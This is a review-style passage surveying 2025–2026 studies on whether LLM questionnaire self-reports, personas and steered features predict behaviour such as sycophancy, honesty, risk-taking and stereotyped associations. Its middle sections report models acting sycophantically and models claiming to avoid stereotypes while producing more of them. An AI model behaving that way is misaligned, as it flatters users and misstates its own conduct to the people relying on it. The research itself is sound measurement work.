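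Without trait-specific personas, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some large models did better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

The researchers then prompted the models to be agreeable, in three ways, and checked how well a model's scores predicted whether it had the persona. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 37 to 81. For sycophancy, the multiplier was at most about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed how the models described themselves but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

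These results concern prompted characters, and they resemble the case of Isolde, who said in every interview that she was ruthless but acted cautiously. Sycophancy hardly changed under the agreeable persona, but this is weak evidence that it belongs to the network, because the default Assistant is already agreeable. Han and colleagues found that chat models described themselves as more agreeable than their pre-trained versions did. A stubborn character would be a stronger test, because it would have more reason to depart from the default.

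### Asking about the behaviour itself

Many of the same researchers later suggested, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), that the 2025 study had used the wrong questions. They note that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing is a better predictor, with a correlation of about .47 between intention and action. The 2025 study had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model did the task without access to its questionnaire answers.

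The new study therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour to come, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. Each model answered two versions of the questions, which described opposite policies, such as deferring to others when unsure and relying on one's own judgement. The researchers ran the questionnaire and the task both in one conversation and in separate ones. The figures below are average correlations between answers and behaviour:

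| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | no clear change |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Big Five scores barely predicted honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking. Their strongest correlations with these behaviours were only .06 to .07, even when the questionnaire and the behavioural tests were in the same conversation. Predicting behaviour therefore required more specific questions, but these were not enough to predict sycophancy.

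The questionnaire itself probably influenced the models. After answering questions about deferring to others, a model may treat deference as the policy it should follow. The models' stated intentions correlated across the two set-ups (*r* = .59), but their sycophantic behaviour did not (*r* = −.02). The correlation of .47 therefore seems to reflect the effect of an earlier part of the conversation on a later part, rather than a lasting tendency to defer.

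The two studies agree about sycophancy when the questionnaire and the behavioural test are in separate conversations. They differ about honesty, where specific questions still predicted behaviour under that condition. The 2025 conclusion that self-reports don't predict behaviour was too general, but the exceptions are limited. Across all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations.

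On stereotypes, models produced more stereotyped associations in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training has changed what models say about bias more than the associations themselves. The answers could still help predict bias if the reader knew about this reversed relationship, but they would be misleading if taken at face value.

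The last column of the table shows results obtained with 30 character descriptions. These personas generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no better at predicting behaviour. This supports the 2025 finding that prompting a model to play a character may change its self-reports without changing its behaviour.

Each correlation in the table compares runs of a single model, so it is also not a personality coefficient. Apart from the two versions of the questions, the runs without personas differed only in general instructions and in settings such as the amount of randomness. Comparing such runs is like asking whether Nora talks more on days when she intends to, whereas Mischel asked whether people who call themselves sociable talk more than other people do. Kocielnik and colleagues report that self-reports are also related to behaviour across different models, and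 consider self-reports useful for choosing between models. Contreras's 25 models give little support for that.

Neither study tried Epstein's remedy of averaging behaviour over many different tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) covered far more situations by turning 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 dilemmas in which a user asks for advice. They tested 25 models without personas. The models' stated values predicted their advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended something impulsive. Those two answers can be consistent, because someone can believe in thinking first and still tell a friend to accept a last-minute invitation.

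### When the context changes

If a model has a stable personality, its trait scores should not change much when it is told that it is in a bar. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to four models and two agent systems (programs that let a model plan and act over several steps). They told each that it was in one of six places, such as a restaurant, or had been through one of six life events, such as losing a job.

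Some life events had large effects. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. Location mostly had smaller effects on the same model. The paper's text and tables give conflicting impressions of how much Claude Sonnet 4 changed after life events, so its comparisons between models call for some caution.

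A chat model cannot get divorced, so it has to portray somebody who just has been. The life events therefore resemble persona prompts, and the changed scores are those of a character. One comparison does help to separate the effect of the network from that of its surroundings. AutoGen, an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini, fell by nearly 20 points in conscientiousness in several locations, while the model on its own typically lost about 2. The weights were the same, so the network alone cannot explain the difference.

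Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. With a low-neuroticism preset, its neuroticism score was about 14 and rose by about 6 points after a divorce. With a high-neuroticism preset, the score was about 55 and fell by almost 3. They conclude that high presets restrain change and low ones amplify it, but the limits of the scale, which Golding warned about, could produce much the same pattern. The study also does not show whether trait-related behaviour would change along with the answers.

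*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* measured moral choices and judgements instead. It added short, unrelated passages to moral problems, describing such things as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. On problems with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral option by an average of about 30 percentage points.

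Most of the drop in Llama came from adding any passage at all, rather than from the bad smell. Neutral passages, about things like getting ready for work, also had an effect. Compared with those, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the models.

Mood mattered more when models judged other people. Unpleasant passages made Gemma-3-4B more likely to call an everyday action wrong, by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one. On longer disputes from Reddit, the direction of the effect varied between models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. Most of the models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, so larger models may be steadier.

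These are average effects of a situation, like the effect of hurry on the seminary students, and they don't show whether the models kept their rank relative to one another. The models had no persona prompts, so the results mainly concern the default Assistant. But one model's written reasoning included the possibility that the person in the story might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. If such reasoning is common, some of the choices may be predictions about a character rather than the Assistant's own moral judgement.

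### Changing a trait from inside the network

Even a strong correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour would not show that a trait inside the network causes the behaviour, because something in the prompt might influence both. Researchers can test for a cause more directly by changing the network's activations while keeping the prompt the same.

The team behind *From Representations to Behaviors* did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features. For each trait, they looked for a feature that was active in descriptions of one reaction to a situation, such as an outgoing one, and much less active in descriptions of the opposite reaction to the same situation. They then strengthened or suppressed that feature while the model advised users in a different set of situations. The table gives the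 percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait:

| Trait | Feature suppressed | No change | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The effects are substantial for extraversion and neuroticism but very small for openness. The same features also changed the model's results on separate tests of social skills. For instance, the model scored higher on managing anger when the agreeableness feature was strengthened than when it was suppressed. The researchers say these changes match findings about people, but they compared so many skills that some matches could be due to chance.

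Only the feature changed, so this is causal evidence that it can alter behaviour. It doesn't show that differences in the feature normally explain differences in behaviour. Giving Nora coffee might make her talkative, but that wouldn't show that talkative people drink more coffee. The percentages are also averages over many situations, so the model may have changed a lot in some and not at all in others.

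The feature is part of the network, but the table shows the behaviour of the default Assistant. To find out whether the feature works the same way for other characters, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the model playing a pirate or a doctor.

The researchers also tried persona prompts, which raised the share of extraverted choices to 57% or lowered it to 21%, depending on the persona. *The Personality Illusion* used different tests, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Advice about whether to go to a party is closely related to extraversion, but an agreeable persona need not change a model's answer to a moral dilemma.

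In *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), Wei, Li and colleagues looked for something more like Mischel's if-then patterns. They prompted models to have opposite personalities, such as extraverted and introverted, and had them answer questions on 30 topics. They recorded which neurons, the small units that make up a network, were active much more often under one prompt than the other. These neurons varied by topic, but similar topics tended to involve similar neurons.

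Wei and colleagues used this to steer the models' personalities. For each new question, they strengthened the neurons associated with the most similar topics. On the harder of their two tests, an AI judge gave Llama-3-8B an average of 9.26 out of 10 for expressing the intended personality. An earlier method that ignores the topic scored 9.09, and a persona prompt scored 9.10.

This is also causal evidence, but it concerns how a network portrays prompted characters, because the researchers found the neurons by comparing personality prompts. The advantage over the earlier method is small, so choosing neurons to suit the topic seems to add little. The study doesn't test whether each network has a distinctive pattern across topics, which an if-then signature would require.

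## What stays the same when a language model changes persona

Researchers can also change only the persona, without altering the network's neurons, and compare the results across several networks. EigenBench did this with five networks and five personas. Several larger studies come closer to a persona-invariance test, although most of the researchers were asking a different question.

### A moral questionnaire under 100 personas

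In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire about what matters in judging right and wrong. Its 30 items cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model played 100 personas and rated every item from 0 to 5 ten times as each persona, producing 30,000 ratings per model.

The researchers calculated each model's moral robustness and moral susceptibility. Robustness is high when a model gives nearly the same rating each time it answers a question as the same persona. Susceptibility is high when its average ratings differ a lot between personas. A robust model may still express entirely different moral views as each persona, so robustness is a kind of temporal stability rather than persona invariance.

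Robustness is one divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. If we undo that division, both figures are in points on the rating scale:

| Model | Spread when the same persona answers again | Spread between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .01 | .75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | .08 | .66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .22 | .67 |
| Grok 4 | .30 | .77 |

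No model passes the simple persona-invariance test. When asked the same question repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ratings over 30 times steadier than Grok 4's, yet changing the persona shifted both models' ratings by about the same amount. Even in Grok 4, ratings varied more than twice as much between personas as between attempts. Across all 15 models, robustness (steadiness between attempts) and susceptibility (variation between personas) were almost unrelated, with *r* = −.03.

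Robustness depends heavily on how much randomness the researcher allows in the model's choice of words. Costa and colleagues set the randomness very low, and at zero every model would give the same answer every time. The robustness score therefore mainly shows how strongly a model favours one number over its neighbours. They also varied the randomness for five OpenAI models, and the models' robustness ranking stayed the same.

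Personas changed the ratings for some moral concerns more than others. Averaged over the models, the rating for authority was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another. The rating for harm was 4.11 without a persona, and 4.20 and 2.91 with the same two personas. These two personas are extreme cases, which the researchers picked to illustrate large shifts.

We can't tell from the published results whether the models keep their rank across personas. Without a persona, average ratings for harm ranged from 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.0 for GPT-4o Mini. If GPT-4o Mini also gave harm more weight than Claude when both played a priest, a soldier and a nurse, that would be cross-situational consistency. But the paper reports averages for each model only without a persona, and averages for particular personas only across all the models combined. Susceptibility doesn't show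 rank either, because it measures how far ratings spread, whatever their average. The researchers have released the individual ratings, so anyone could check.

All of these are also answers to a questionnaire, and in *The Personality Illusion* personas changed such answers much more than they changed behaviour.

### What pre-training and post-training contribute

Models from the same developer were similarly robust. The developer accounted for 96% of the variance in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), with Claude models at the top and Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models at the bottom. For susceptibility, the developer accounted for 54% of the variance, which was not statistically significant. Sorting 15 random numbers into the same six families would account for about 36% on average.

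Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mostly determines robustness, while pre-training mostly determines susceptibility. Susceptibility varied little between models, and they argue that developers pre-train their models on similar text but post-train them differently. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A developer's models usually share much of their pre-training too, and the researchers didn't compare any model before and after post-training. Susceptibility may also have varied little because every model received the same 100 personas and 30 questions.

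Zhou and colleagues did make before-and-after comparisons, using seven pairs of small open networks. Their basic measure is the effect of changing one attribute of a persona on the odds of one answer over another. Suppose that a network prefers a risky option by 4 to 1 as a risk-taker and by 1 to 1 as a cautious person. The attribute has changed the odds by a factor of four. (The researchers use logarithms of the odds, so that factors become differences.)

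After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. Post-training can therefore greatly change how strongly a network responds to personas, which is evidence against the idea that pre-training largely determines it. However, the two studies use different scales, and a network that becomes more certain about everything will show larger effects on the odds even if its ratings from 0 to 5 hardly change.

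Pre-training seems to matter more for which answers each persona changes, and in which direction. Zhou and colleagues used one network's persona effects to predict another's, with a single adjustment for overall strength. The prediction typically accounted for 47% of the squared size of the effects. The figure was about 70% for Tülu and Llama-3.1, which share a pre-trained network. That is only one pair, but Costa and colleagues need this kind of evidence for their argument.

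### Whether a network's response to personas is its own

As we have seen, post-training strengthens some persona effects more than others, and OLMo-3's own multipliers for these changes predicted its answers to new questions better than multipliers from other networks did. Compared with a single multiplier for all effects, OLMo-3's own multipliers reduced the squared prediction error by 3.1 percentage points, while those from the other six pairs of networks increased it by an average of 1.8 points, even after an adjustment for overall strength.

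The borrowed multipliers did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of the 42 combinations of lender and borrower, and significantly worse in 29. When the researchers let the prediction give less weight to the borrowed differences between attributes, the significant losses disappeared, but the typical improvement was only 0.03 points.

These losses provide little information about most networks other than OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the only two with a clearly detectable pattern of their own. If a network has almost no pattern to predict, other networks' patterns won't predict it either.

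A distinctive pattern should also persist when the prompt changes slightly. When the researchers reworded the prompts, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Replacing only the worked examples before each question had less effect, and the old multipliers were still useful in four of the six pairs. In a separate study with personas from five countries, multipliers fitted to personas from one country helped predict the responses of personas from another in all five networks tested.

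The old and new multipliers looked nearly identical until the researchers subtracted the average. Relying on that resemblance can make predictions worse. Suppose the multipliers for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9 with the first wording, and 0.9 and 1.1 with the second. Without subtracting the average, the two patterns correlate at .98. But using the first pattern to predict the second gives four times the squared error of using 1 for both attributes.

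Subtracting the average, like standardising the scores at the summer camp, is meant to remove a large shared component that would otherwise hide the differences. But the camp researchers compared each child with the average of all the children in each situation, whereas Zhou and colleagues subtracted one overall average from each network's pattern. If post-training strengthened the effect of religion in every network, that shared change would remain in their figures and make different networks look alike. To follow the camp study exactly, they would also have to subtract each attribute's average over all the networks.

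The centred figures still allow a rough comparison. When the wording stayed the same, multipliers from two halves of the questions agreed at an estimated .80 to .92. The median correlation between different networks was .24. Qwen3.5's patterns correlated with its original ones at only .20 after rewording and .27 with new examples. So a network's pattern is very repeatable when the wording is fixed, but its pattern under new wording may be no closer to the original than to another network's.

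That result isn't damaging, because the multipliers measure how training changed the effects of personas, not traits. If post-training doubles a tiny effect of gender and increases a large effect of risk tolerance by half, gender has the larger multiplier, but risk tolerance still affects the finished network much more.

A further analysis compared the persona effects in finished networks directly. After one adjustment for overall strength, a network's effects under the original wording accounted for 70% to 82% of its effects under new wording. For each of the six networks, no other network's effects accounted for as much, although Tülu's came very close for Llama-3.1. Networks therefore seem to have their own ways of responding to personas, and these hold up better under rewording than the multipliers do.

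Comparing a network's choices under two personas doesn't show what it does regardless of persona. If a second network prefers the risky option by 16 to 1 as a risk-taker and by 4 to 1 as a cautious person, the attribute again changes the odds by a factor of four. The second network prefers risk much more strongly in both roles, but that difference cancels out in the comparison. Researchers use the simple persona-invariance test to look for this kind of constant preference.

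### When different characters become alike

The attributes in that study had large effects partly because each prompt mentioned only one attribute. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full character profile, its effect in the pre-trained networks shrank to between 2% and 10% of its usual size. A long description may therefore produce a less distinctive character than a short one.

*The Chameleon's Limit* examines this problem in finished networks. The researchers call it "persona collapse" when characters with different profiles behave alike. To measure it, they compared each network's 1,144 characters with 2,058 people in the United States who had answered the same 44-item personality questionnaire. They drew a small region around each person's answers and counted how many regions contained at least one character's answers.

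They also calculated the effective number of answer options in use, which is 1 if every character gives the same answer and 5 if the characters use all five options equally:

| Network | Human regions reached | Options used, personality | Options used, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 16% | 1.36 | 4.27 |

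For comparison, the people used 3.69 options on the personality questionnaire. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 helped the simulated populations cover only slightly more of the human range.

A disposition is what someone tends to do, which may differ from what they can do. A child who talks through every lesson may be able to keep quiet. If a language model's personas all give the same answer, the model may be unable to predict how their answers would differ, or it may be able to but tend towards one answer anyway.

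In the table, CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B each varied far more on one task than on the other, so neither is generally unable to vary. However, a network that chose ratings at random would also use all the options. Since political ideology explained almost none of the variation in moral ratings, CoSER-Llama-8B's wide range is no evidence that it portrayed liberals and conservatives well. Similarly, MiniMax-M2-Her, a network trained for role-play, wrote the most complex self-introductions by one measure, but about 83% of the variation in their linguistic features came from differences between introductions for the same character.

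Language models can follow some parts of a profile. Qwen3-32B's personality scores correlated at .94 with the trait levels that the profiles assigned, but it exaggerated those levels. Characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, and psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge. In their self-introductions, the eight models mentioned a character's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%.

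Role-play training provides some evidence that limited capacity is not the only reason a model's characters miss many of the human regions. Llama-3.1-8B's characters reached 47% of those regions. Further training on fictional characters produced CoSER-Llama-8B, which is the same size, but its characters reached 16%. A lack of step-by-step reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because turning it off in Qwen3-32B did not change how many regions its characters reached.

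A more direct test would ask the network to predict how a conservative farmer would answer, then to answer as that farmer. If the prediction is right but the network still gives its usual answer when playing the farmer, it tends toward that answer even when it can predict a different one. If the prediction is also wrong, the network may not have learned enough about such people. *The Chameleon's Limit* doesn't include this comparison. It also doesn't include any leading general-purpose models, which may have learned more about how people differ.

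### Recognising a model without personas

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* held the character fixed and tested whether the model could be recognised. Nine models answered seven questionnaires, with 157 items in all, five times in English and five times in Chinese. A program trained on four of the repetitions correctly identified the model behind the fifth about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

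The program's best results were 78% when it learned from English and was tested on Chinese, and 73% the other way round. The models' profiles therefore changed with the language but remained recognisable. In Chinese, models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority, and lower on fairness and agreeableness.

Models also differed in how often they refused to answer. An item counted as unanswered if the model gave no valid answer in five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of items unanswered, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left only 2%. A program given only the list of items each model had left unanswered could still identify the model in 67% to 78% of cases. Kimi-K2 left 34% of items unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese, so testing it in one language would give a poor idea of how it responds in the other.

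The researchers then used slightly different instructions. GPT-5.4 changed little, while some other models changed more. But the two rounds were about two months apart, in April and June 2026, and the companies may have updated their models in between.

By psychology's criteria, these profiles are stable over repetitions, distinctive, and partly consistent across languages. But they describe only the default Assistant, because the models had instructions to answer as themselves and not to role-play, so they are not evidence of persona invariance. As we saw in the previous section, some of what makes them recognisable may also be a bias towards particular answers. A researcher could adapt the method by training the program on answers from the default Assistant and testing it on answers from a pirate, a priest and a teacher. Success would show that something recognisable carries over between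 personas, but not that it is a moral or personality trait.

### One character in several situations

A pirate persona that was equally cheerful at a feast and a funeral would be consistent, but not much like a person. Researchers study this kind of consistency by keeping the persona the same and changing the situation, so the character corresponds to the person in the person-situation debate.

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) prompted a model to play a character high or low in one of the Big Five traits. The character then got to know someone, argued over a refund, decided which artworks to rescue from a fire, and comforted someone in distress. Its partner was always a model without a personality prompt. Another model rated the characters' personalities from the conversations. The high and low characters differed more when getting to know someone or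 choosing artworks than when arguing over a refund or comforting someone.

The researchers interpret these changes through Fleeson's theory that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. They conclude that the characters were adapting to the situation rather than being inconsistent. The ratings are compatible with this conclusion, but almost everyone is less friendly when arguing over money than when making small talk. To find a character's own distribution, the researchers would have to test the character in several conversations of each kind and check that the same differences recurred. They would also need human conversations for comparison.

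Behaviour also varied between settings. Agreeable characters reached agreement in 20% of the refund disputes and 90% of the artwork decisions, compared with 0% and 70% for disagreeable ones. Extraverts agreed more often than introverts about the artworks (80% against 40%) but less often about refunds (10% against 20%). Every reported rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that there were only about ten conversations per group. If so, the difference over refunds is a single conversation, and the apparent interaction between extraversion and setting may not be real.

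The characters' choice of words hardly changed across the four settings. On a standard index of positive emotion words, the agreeable characters scored between 10.3 and 10.4, and the disagreeable ones between 4.6 and 4.7. An agreeable human would probably sound less cheerful when disputing a refund than when making friends. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they describe the character with adjectives such as "kind", "warm" and "cooperative". Such a prompt acts as a strong situation that calls for warmth in every conversation.

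To judge whether characters are too consistent, we need to know how much people vary. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written in three communities. They used language models to score the posts on 26 psychological scales. Differences between posts by the same user accounted for 72% to 74% of the variance in scores, and differences between users accounted for the rest.

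These figures fit the older research on how much people vary from moment to moment, but the within-user share includes measurement error, which could be large. The researchers scored each post by two methods, and the two scores for the same scale correlated at only .06 on average. They point out that agreement was much higher for the overall shape of a post's profile (*r* = .71), and that scores differed between communities in expected ways, such as higher neuroticism in posts from a forum about suicide. These differences show that the setting had real effects, but not that it accounts for most of the 72% to 74%.

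Harry and colleagues also had three models answer 127 questions, each with a description of one of six psychological types or with no description. The replies changed when a description was included, but did not differ significantly from one type to another (*p* = .054). The researchers call the models "state-blind", which is a strong conclusion from a result so close to the usual threshold, especially because their measure, similarity of meaning, may miss a change from a brisk tone to a gentle one. The descriptions also represented the user seeking advice, so the experiment tests how the Assistant adapts to other people and tells us little about how much a character varies.

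Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, tested characters more directly and found that those with fixed written profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, varying far less than real people. They then had the situation first select an identity, such as parent or employee, for the model to act out. These characters' variation was closer to the human pattern on all five personality traits tested. However, the human data came from Reddit users, and if errors in scoring their posts inflated their variation, the fixed characters would have looked more rigid than they were.

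Harry and Feng also offer a proof, under two assumptions, that a fixed profile cannot reproduce the part of a person's response to a situation that is specific to that person. This result is easy to over-interpret, because a profile can stay fixed and still describe how someone's behaviour varies with the situation. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, a person's connections between thoughts and feelings stay fixed, and a change of situation is enough to produce different behaviour. A written profile could likewise describe an if-then signature by saying that a man is aggressive towards people under his power and friendly to those above him. The usual profile, a list of general traits and demographic facts, leaves such patterns out.

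The new design did not capture individual patterns either. In a simulation of a survey about advertisements for clinical trials, it reproduced the overall effect of people's trust in the healthcare system on their ratings, but not the survey's main finding, that the most effective theme depends on how much a person trusts the system. For every design the researchers tried, the match between a character's particular responses and those of the real person was close to zero.
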